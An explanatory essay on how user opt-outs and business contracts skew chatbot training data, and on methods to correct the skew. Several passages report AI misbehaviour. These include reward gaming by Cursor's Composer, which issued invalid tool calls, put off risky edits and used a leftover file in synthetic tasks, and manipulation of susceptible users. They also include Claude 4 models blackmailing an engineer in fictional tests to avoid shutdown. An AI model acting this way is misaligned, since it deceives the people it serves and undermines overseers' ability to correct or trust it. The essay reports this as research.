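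Attempts to prevent this worked only partly. Adding ordinary safety data improved the model's scores on the standard tests. But it did little in the therapy setting, even when it made up 75% of the training data. Filtering out harmful conversations helped more, but the booking assistant, which no longer lied about bookings, learned to talk people out of travelling instead.

Reliable feedback from 98% of users didn't protect the other 2%, because the model could tell the groups apart. Similarly, restoring the missing data from business users might not stop a model from flattering the personal users who reward it. Leaving people out could even protect them in this one respect. If the susceptible users had all opted out, training would not have rewarded the model for manipulating them.

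The result also bears on whether the tastes of personal users affect how a model behaves in professional work. Williams and colleagues found that harmful behaviour learned in one setting often appeared in others. A model that can tell users apart might flatter someone planning a party and still correct an accountant's mistakes, but a developer can't count on that separation.

Their models learned from simulated ratings, and the researchers admit that some of the simulations were unrealistic. Later work with real people found milder effects. An assistant that learned from Meta's users became too cheerful and said goodbye too often, which is much less serious than encouraging drug use, and preference data from real raters showed only a weak overall preference for validation. But neither study tested for a small susceptible group, and no one seems to have reproduced the targeting with real users.

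*LLM Hypnosis* (2025) showed that a few ordinary users can lead a model to spread false information to everyone by giving it a small amount of malicious feedback. Those users were trying to mislead the model, whereas most people who remain in the data under consent rules are just using it.

### When discarding data creates an incentive

Cursor's training on live interactions in 2026 shows how a rule for dropping data can change a model's behaviour. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* how the company updates its coding model, Composer. Cursor releases a version, collects billions of tokens of interactions with it, converts users' responses into rewards, adjusts the model and tests the new version. The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions a day.

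In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the model's code was 2.28% more likely to stay in the user's project, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and delays fell by 10.3%. These gains are modest, but they come from people doing their own work. Jackson and colleagues don't report separate results for users in Privacy Mode, whose code Cursor doesn't train on. Those results would show whether training on other users' data also helps users in Privacy Mode.

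Cursor originally discarded any training example in which Composer issued an invalid tool call, which is a command to read a file or run a program. Composer then learned to issue invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could never earn a negative reward.

The arithmetic is easiest to see in an earlier Cursor model, Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of its reward: 0.75 if the user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if the user rejects it, and 0 if Tab suggests nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for making a suggestion is:

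0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

Cursor's Tab model does best by making a suggestion only when there is at least a 25% chance that the user will accept it. Cursor wanted this because bad suggestions distract people. The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

Discarding invalid tool calls accidentally gave Composer a similar option. Suppose Composer's rewards had the same values and it faced a task with a 10% chance of success. An honest attempt would have an expected reward of −0.15, while a broken call would earn 0. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as failures. In this example, a broken call would then earn −0.25, so an honest attempt would again be the better choice.

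Composer also learned to avoid penalties by putting off risky edits and asking the user to clarify the request. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that Composer was editing less and less, and changed the reward.

Most consent exclusions can't create this kind of incentive, because the model can't trigger them. A law firm's contract or a subscriber's privacy setting excludes the conversation whether the answer is good or bad. Training never penalises mistakes in those conversations, but the model can't avoid penalties by moving other conversations into the excluded group.

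Deletion is a possible exception. If people tend to delete chats in which the assistant was useless or upsetting, training will penalise mediocre answers but miss the worst ones. Someone might also opt out altogether after a particularly bad answer. The effect would be weakest in a system like Cursor's, which can learn from an interaction within hours, and stronger for a developer that assembles its training data months later. No published evidence shows that a chatbot has learned to exploit this, and the incentive is probably weak, because most people who get a bad answer close the window without deleting the chat.

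### Does safety training on chats carry over to agents?

Business contracts make much of the traffic in which an assistant works as an agent unavailable for training. This would matter less if a model that learned good behaviour in chats behaved equally well as an agent, but recent findings on whether it does are mixed.

In fictional tests, Anthropic's Claude 4 models, released in 2025, sometimes did things such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Teaching Claude Why* that the main cause was a gap in the models' training, rather than training that accidentally rewarded such behaviour. Nearly all the exercises meant to make Claude 4 harmless had been chats without tools, which had worked for models that people mostly talked to but didn't prepare Claude 4 to act on its own.

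*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) reports a similar weakness in less dramatic situations. Four safety-trained models all scored poorly on safety in 144 multi-step tasks with simulated tools, even though nobody was trying to trick them. Further safety training made them behave much more safely, and 84% of that improvement remained after the researchers trained them to be more helpful. The models could learn to be safe agents, but their earlier training hadn't been enough to teach them this.

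The argument that chats can be enough comes from Anthropic's attempts to correct Claude's misbehaviour. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on different kinds of examples and measured how often it misbehaved in three fictional scenarios: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Extra training | Amount of data | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| An AI declines to misbehave in similar scenarios | 30 million tokens | 15% |
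| The same, with the AI explaining its ethical reasons | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| A larger set with ethical reasons | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Chats advising a user who faces an ethical dilemma | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

The advice chats involved no tools, and the dilemma was always the user's, not the AI's. Training on them still worked as well as training on 28 times as much data that closely resembled the test. Much of the effect depended on the quality of the answers, each of which Claude had rewritten to fit Anthropic's written principles for its behaviour. Without that step, the rate was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training.

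Training on scenarios close to the test could also make a model look safer than it is. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had such training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic trained with the broader methods. In another experiment, adding descriptions of tools to ordinary chat exercises produced a small but significant improvement, even though the model never needed the tools.

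Chat training can therefore carry over to agents, but a developer can't assume that any large collection of chats will have this effect. The chats that worked were synthetic. Anthropic reduced blackmail without using business customers' conversations, so a lack of business data doesn't rule out fixing this kind of failure.

Routine business tasks may be harder to cover this way, because the developer often doesn't know the right answer in advance. An agent paying a company's bills might find two invoices that could be duplicates, and it could pay both, hold one back, or stop and ask. Almost everyone agrees that an AI shouldn't blackmail an engineer, but finance departments differ on how often they want to be interrupted, and a small firm may prefer a delay that would anger a large one. Cursor could correct Composer's excessive questions because it saw how the model behaved with real programmers.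 A developer can write synthetic invoices, but it still has to guess when an accounts manager would want the agent to ask.

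## Can developers correct for the missing users?

Developers can correct for some missing users, mainly people on personal plans who resemble others who stayed in the data. Excluded business customers are harder to correct for, because no calculation can recover the judgements of a group with nobody in the data. A developer can look for people to stand in for these customers, study what the customers do without training on it, or rely less on users' judgements in general.

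### Counting some users more than once

The standard statistical correction is inverse probability weighting. If a certain kind of user has a one-in-two chance of being in the data, the developer counts each included user of that kind as two. In general, a user whose chance of inclusion is *p* gets a weight of 1/*p*.

This works because a user with probability *p* of being included adds 1/*p* to the total if included and nothing otherwise. Each user therefore adds *p* × 1/*p* = 1 on average, whatever the value of *p*.

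In a hypothetical example, 1,000 people have personal plans, and 10% of free users and 50% of paying users refuse to let the developer train on their data. The developer wants to know how many of the 1,000 prefer an agreeable answer to a blunt correction.

| | Free | Paid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Users who allow training | 540 | 200 | 740 |
| Of those, prefer the agreeable answer | 378 (70%) | 80 (40%) | 458 (62%) |
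| Weight | 1/0.9 = 1.11 | 1/0.5 = 2 | |
| Weighted number who prefer it | 420 | 160 | 580 out of 1,000 (58%) |

The raw data gives 62% and the weighted data gives 58%. The weighted figure is correct if the people who refused have the same tastes as people on the same plan who didn't. To train a reward model this way, the developer would apply the weights to the comparisons, so that wrongly predicting a paying user's choice adds nearly twice as much to the training loss as wrongly predicting a free user's.

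Large weights make the result less reliable. The 740 weighted users in the table give about as much precision as 680 equally weighted ones. If only four of the 400 paying users had stayed, each would have a weight of 100, and the 544 remaining users would give about as much precision as 25 equally weighted ones. One unusual paying user could then shift the result by several points.

Weighting users by the inverse of their chance of inclusion fails for a group with no chance, because its weight would be 1/0. *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity* (2025) applies the same method to job applicants. Hiring managers assess only applicants who pass an initial screening, so the researchers gave more weight to those who had seemed unlikely to pass. This removes the bias only if the screening is somewhat noisy, so that a few unlikely candidates get through. A hospital's contract keeps out every conversation,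 which leaves none to give more weight. Some businesses do share their data, but counting a start-up a hundred times to represent a bank assumes that the two want the same things.

Weighting also falls short when people refuse for reasons the developer can't see. In the example, suppose paying users who stayed prefer the agreeable answer 50% of the time and those who refused prefer it 30%. The true figure is still 58%, but the raw data now gives 65% and the weighted data 62%. Weighting removes about two fifths of the error, and the developer can't detect the rest from the data.

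A correction fell similarly short in a test where researchers knew the true rate. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) measured how often a model's written reasoning reflected how the model reached its answer. The rate was 50.7% across all problems, but about 58% among those the model had solved correctly. Weighting the solved problems by how many steps they involved removed only 23% of the gap, or 34% with a more flexible calculation. The solved problems evidently differed in ways that the number of steps didn't capture.

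Weighting can even make a reward model worse. Wang and colleagues hid some of the judgements in three public datasets, trained reward models on the rest, and compared the models' scores with the full data. On one dataset, an uncorrected model explained 12% of the variation in people's real preferences, while a model with plain weighting explained only 6%. On another, weighting helped a little (59% instead of 55%), and on the third it made almost no difference. The researchers' method, which also accounts for people who liked an answer but didn't react to it, did much better on all three.

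### Tagging refusals and paying a random sample

A correction for refusals is usually impossible to check, because nobody knows what the people who refused would have contributed. In *Valuing Intrinsic and Instrumental Preferences for Privacy* (2021), Tesary Lin, one of the two researchers behind the Facebook experiment, avoided this problem by collecting the data first. Participants gave personal details and chose between smartwatches in a survey, then decided which of their answers to share with a company. Lin then simulated a company that used the shared answers to set each customer's price for a smartwatch, and tested two ways of correcting for the refusals.

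In the first, called tagging, the company gives its pricing model a record of which answers each customer declined to share. The ideal prices, set with everyone's data, would have averaged $199. The model's prices averaged $179 without tags and $194 with them, so tagging removed about three quarters of the error in the average.

However, tagging barely improved the prices for individuals. The company's losses from imperfect prices fell from $2,441 to $2,384 per 1,000 customers, a difference far smaller than the uncertainty in either figure. A tag shows how refusers differ from other people on average, but not how they differ from one another.

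An accurate average would still be useful to a chatbot developer, since the 14-point error in the budget example was an error in an average. But Lin's participants could withhold their income and still share their choice of smartwatch, so the company had some data to attach the tags to. A chatbot opt-out removes nearly everything, though OpenAI may still use conversations the person has rated. If OpenAI recorded each rater's training setting, it could check whether people who opt out judge answers differently from other raters, although those who rate answers may not be typical of everyone who opts out.

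Lin's other correction is to pay a small, randomly chosen group of customers enough that nearly all of them share everything. The company gets less data than if it asked everybody, but the data is representative.

The random sample is also much cheaper than buying data from everyone. Having to ask for consent cost the simulated company $1.44 per customer, and customers withheld 5.31 answers each on average. Each missing answer was therefore worth about 27 cents to the company, while participants wanted an average of between 14 cents and $2.37, depending on the question. But about 88 cents of the $1.44 came from having a worse pricing model, and a better model improves the prices for all customers, including those who sold nothing. If the company buys complete data from a fraction *r* of its customers, at no more than $2.37 per answer, it breaks even when:

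0.88 / *r* = 2.37 × 5.31

This gives an *r* of about 7%, so sampling would be worthwhile if 7% of customers or fewer were enough to train a good model.

A chatbot developer might need far fewer people than that. In the budget example, asking 1,000 randomly chosen users would usually give an answer within about 3 percentage points of the truth, whereas the data from all the personal users was 14 points off. The developer could keep training on its large, skewed pool and use the random sample to measure the skew.

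Not everyone will share data for money, though. Some of Lin's simulated customers expected that revealing their answers would cost them $20 to $50 in higher prices, so an offer of $2 hardly affected what they shared. A lawyer who sells a client's confidences risks their career, and a hospital can't sell its patients' records to a chatbot company at any price. The law may also limit payments. In the 2020 version of the paper, Lin quotes a California rule that a business may not pay for data unless it can make a "good-faith estimate" of the data's worth, which would be difficult to do for one conversation among billions.

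### Who can stand in for business customers?

Some companies use data from their own staff. GitHub built its first Copilot models from public data and code samples written for the purpose, then added interactions from Microsoft employees. It reports "meaningful improvements", including higher acceptance rates in several languages, but gives no figures and doesn't say whether the people accepting more suggestions were Microsoft staff or customers. GitHub also planned to add data from its own employees.

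Microsoft's programmers are in some ways ideal substitutes for the missing users. They maintain old, enormous, heavily reviewed code that is scarce in data from personal accounts, and Microsoft can agree to training on it because it owns the code. But they use Microsoft's tools, follow its conventions, and have colleagues who know how Copilot works. A programmer at an insurer may spend the day on a decades-old claims system that nobody fully understands. The two may disagree about how much an assistant should change without asking, even if they write in the same programming language.

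Partner programmes, such as Anthropic's for Claude Code, bring in work from outside the company, though probably little from banks or hospitals. The organisations that join may also be unusually keen on AI, and so put up with faults that would make a more sceptical customer give up.

People who exchange conversations for free access, as OpenAI's free-token customers do, may use a chatbot differently from other people. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) compared Claude conversations with WildChat, whose contributors got free access to a chatbot. Coding was common in both, but WildChat also contained many requests to write prompts for the image generator Midjourney, which weren't among the main uses of Claude. The chatbots and their users differed in other ways, so the free access may not be the cause. Still, a developer that trained mostly on WildChat would have prepared its model for many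 image-prompt requests that Claude's users rarely made.

Developers can also ask people what they want. In December 2025, Anthropic used an automated interviewer to interview 81,000 Claude users, and it may use their answers to improve its models. An interview can reach an accountant whose work conversations are unavailable for training, as long as the accountant can describe the work without revealing a client's figures. But interviewees are volunteers, so they may not represent all users. In a later Anthropic survey, managers made up 23% of respondents, while management tasks made up only 4% of Claude sessions, though managers may mostly use Claude for other tasks. People also often can't say in advance how they want an assistant to behave, because they only notice a bad habit when it annoys them.

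Paying experts gives a developer more control over whose judgements it collects than offering free tokens does. If it lacks judgements from auditors, it can hire some from both small and large firms and have them compare answers on realistic accounts. But the hired auditors won't have to sign those accounts or explain an error to a client, so they might praise a thorough, cautious answer that they would find exasperating late at night before a filing deadline.

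Microsoft's programmers, small partner firms and hired experts are each unrepresentative of the excluded businesses in a different way, so if all three preferred an assistant that asked fewer questions, most excluded businesses probably would too. If the groups disagreed, the developer would at least know not to treat any one of them as representative of businesses in general.

### Measuring use without training on it

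A developer can also study excluded conversations without training on them. Anthropic does this with Clio, a system that summarises how people use Claude without Anthropic's staff having to read the chats.

Clio uses a language model to describe each conversation in a sentence or so, leaving out private details. It converts the descriptions into lists of numbers that are close together when the meanings are similar, and groups the conversations by these numbers. A model then gives each group a title and a summary. Clio discards groups with too few conversations or accounts, and another model removes any summary that still contains private information. The output might show, for example, that 2% of conversations are about reconciling invoices.

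Clio is cheap and fairly accurate. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49. In a test on 19,476 artificial chats in 15 languages, Clio assigned 94% to the right topic. In a sample of 5,000 real chats, about 10% contained private information, but the privacy checker found none in the final summaries. The protection isn't perfect, and *CLIOPATRA* (2026) studies how an attacker could extract private information from such summaries.

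Anthropic's terms treat training and summarising differently. Its *Commercial Terms of Service* forbids training on business customers' content and classes that content as confidential, but doesn't mention Clio. According to the help page *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*, the company may use Clio for research and to study how people use its products in aggregate, and may publish the results. That page is in Anthropic's *Commercial Customers* help collection, which suggests that the company considers summaries of business use allowed.

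The table shows what Anthropic appears to do in practice.

| Traffic | Training by default? | Summaries? |
|---|---|---|
| Personal plans, training allowed | Yes | Yes |
| Personal plans, training refused | No | Probably for chats, but a 2026 pilot left out their Claude Code sessions |
| API, direct from Anthropic | No | Yes, in the Economic Index |
| Team and Enterprise plans | No | Apparently allowed, but the 2024 study and the 2026 pilot left them out |
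| Customers with zero data retention | No | Left out in 2024 |

The second row is partly an inference. In 2024 Anthropic didn't train on anyone's chats by default, so most of the million conversations in the Clio study must have come from people who had never agreed to training. For the 2026 pilot with outside researchers, Anthropic mentions limiting the Claude Code sample to people who allowed training, but it mentions no such limit for the other data.

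The API row matters most for business use. Anthropic describes its direct API traffic as mostly coming from businesses, and the Economic Index publishes summaries of it. So the company already knows a good deal about what many of these customers do, even though it can't train on their conversations. The direct API doesn't include traffic that reaches Claude through Amazon or Google, and Anthropic generally doesn't store what customers send under zero data retention. The gap left by zero retention may grow. Anthropic normally requires data to be kept for 30 days with its newest models, according to its *API and data retention*, but *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that the company has promised to eventually give businesses the protections of zero retention on such models.

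With these summaries, a developer could measure some of what it now guesses. If invoices account for 5% of API use but only 0.5% of the pool, the developer knows to ask its paid experts to write more invoice conversations. It could also give more weight to the few invoice conversations already in the pool, which would help if freelancers and large companies want the same things from an invoice assistant.

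Matching the tasks isn't always enough, though. Anthropic's June 2026 report rates how much Claude decides for itself on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average is 0.37 points higher in Claude Code than in chats and Cowork. Roughly two thirds of the difference arises because people delegate more of the work in Claude Code, even on the same kind of task. Half of the chats and Cowork sessions that produce a blog post take 13 or more rounds, while the typical Claude Code session that produces one contains a single request. A developer that matched only the tasks would get the right number of blog posts, but could still train its model to respond as if twelve more messages were coming.

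Summaries also lose the rarest uses, because Clio discards small groups to protect privacy. Forty patent lawyers with an unusual problem might disappear from the summaries as well as from the training data. When a long conversation covers several subjects, Clio sometimes leaves out part of what the person asked for. And a summary of what people asked doesn't show which answer they would have preferred. Clio could count how often users complain or correct Claude, but the developer would still have to work out what a better answer looked like.

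### Relying less on users

The missing users matter little if users' judgements play only a small part in training, and developers can probably keep that part small. Written principles and automatic tests don't depend on who uses the product, and training on synthetic advice chats was enough to reduce Claude's blackmail in Anthropic's tests. A developer can also generate as many practice tasks as its budget allows, including tasks for professions whose real conversations it will never see.

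Cursor trained Composer 2.5 on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2, according to *Introducing Composer 2.5*. For some of these tasks, an AI agent takes a working program with many tests and deletes the code for one feature, leaving the rest usable. Composer then has to rebuild the feature, and the tests determine its reward. This process doesn't require a customer's permission to train on a conversation.

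Synthetic tasks have their own problems. Composer learned to exploit loopholes in some of these tasks, and in one case it used a leftover file to work out part of the deleted code. Cursor caught this with monitoring tools. Such a loophole is easier to fix than the absence of a profession from the user data, because the developer can inspect the whole task.

The more serious difficulty is that someone has to decide which tasks to generate, and invented requests can look very different from real ones. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) compares public coding tests with tasks taken from its own engineers' sessions. The typical real task required changes to 181 lines of code, against 7 to 10 in two popular public tests. The engineers described it in 390 characters, while the public tests used between 1,185 and 3,055. A developer who invents tasks might therefore make them smaller and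 explain them more fully than real users would.

Cursor avoided this by matching its training tasks to the most common kinds of real use. But its idea of a realistic session came partly from its own engineers, another group of employees standing in for customers.

Training a model's coding style and communication still depends on somebody's judgement. Cursor gives Composer separate rewards for each. When somebody notices and objects to a habit, such as writing long passages of reasoning in code comments, Cursor adds a new reward to discourage it.

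Principles and synthetic tasks probably make the skew minor for serious misconduct and for work that a computer can check. They help less with tone, length and when to ask a question, where personal and business users also seem most likely to differ. But they turn part of the problem into a shortage of examples, which a developer can find by counting and fix by writing more.

Synthetic tasks work well with summaries of real use, and Anthropic has already combined the two for testing. According to the *Clio* entry in a third-party index to the Claude Mythos Preview system card, summaries of real use informed 3,170 of the 3,600 tasks in one evaluation. Using summaries of business conversations to write training tasks would go further. The model would never see a customer's words, but a customer whose contract rules out training might reasonably ask why its work had shaped the training tasks.

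### Should refusing cost people their influence?

One could argue that developers have no duty to correct a skewed pool of data, because the skew results from users' free choices. On this view, opting out is like not voting. People who stay at home on election day can't complain that they had no say in the result, and chatbot users who opt out lose nothing except their say in training. GitHub, for example, promises that people who refuse training keep all of Copilot's features.

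The comparison between opting out and not voting is weaker than it looks, because voting doesn't require people to hand over a year of private correspondence. A therapist may care a great deal about how an assistant talks to people in distress, but refuse to let their conversations be used for training because of a duty to clients. For an employee on a business plan, the employer made the choice by signing the contract. Taking influence away from these people punishes them for discretion that most of us would want them to show.

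Developers could do more to let users influence a model without disclosing their conversations. For example, they could let someone who has opted out rate an answer, and record only the rating and a broad topic. Such ratings would be of little use for training a reward model, which also requires the text of the answer, but they would show whether people who opt out are less satisfied than others. The developer could then pay volunteers to help find out why.

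One complaint about business customers is that they benefit from other users' data without supplying any. GitHub justifies its policy partly by saying that training on individuals' interactions will improve its models "for all users", which includes companies on its business plans. For example, data from a student on the free plan can help improve a tool that a multinational bank uses.

The usual defence of exempting businesses is that they contribute money instead, which funds training and the free plan. That justifies using data from a student who pays nothing, but not from someone who pays for Copilot Pro and whose data GitHub still uses by default. It would be fairer to give paying individuals the same default as paying organisations, though this would remove even more professional work from the training data. The exemption also has a less obvious drawback for businesses, which get an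 assistant whose manner was shaped by other people's data. If a bank finds its assistant too chatty and flattering, that is partly because its own contract keeps its data out of training.

Another objection to correcting for refusers is that inferring what they want may seem like taking indirectly what they declined to give. The strength of this objection depends on the method. Giving extra weight to paying users who stayed in the data requires only a count of those who opted out, and nothing they wrote. Summarising refusers' chats uses their words, and some of them would be surprised to learn that switching off training doesn't prevent this. A clear notice and a separate switch for summaries would deal with most of that problem, though the switch would leave new gaps in the summaries.

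Tagging is the most troubling method, because it treats the refusal itself as information about the person. In Lin's simulation, the tags made the average price more accurate by raising it, so customers paid more because of what the company learned from their refusal. Lin notes that early drafts of California's privacy law would have banned companies from basing prices on privacy choices alone. A chatbot developer could use tags more innocently, to check whether its reward model suits people who opt out. But if it also used them to guess what an individual refuser is like and adjust the assistant's answers, opting out would give the developer more information about that person.
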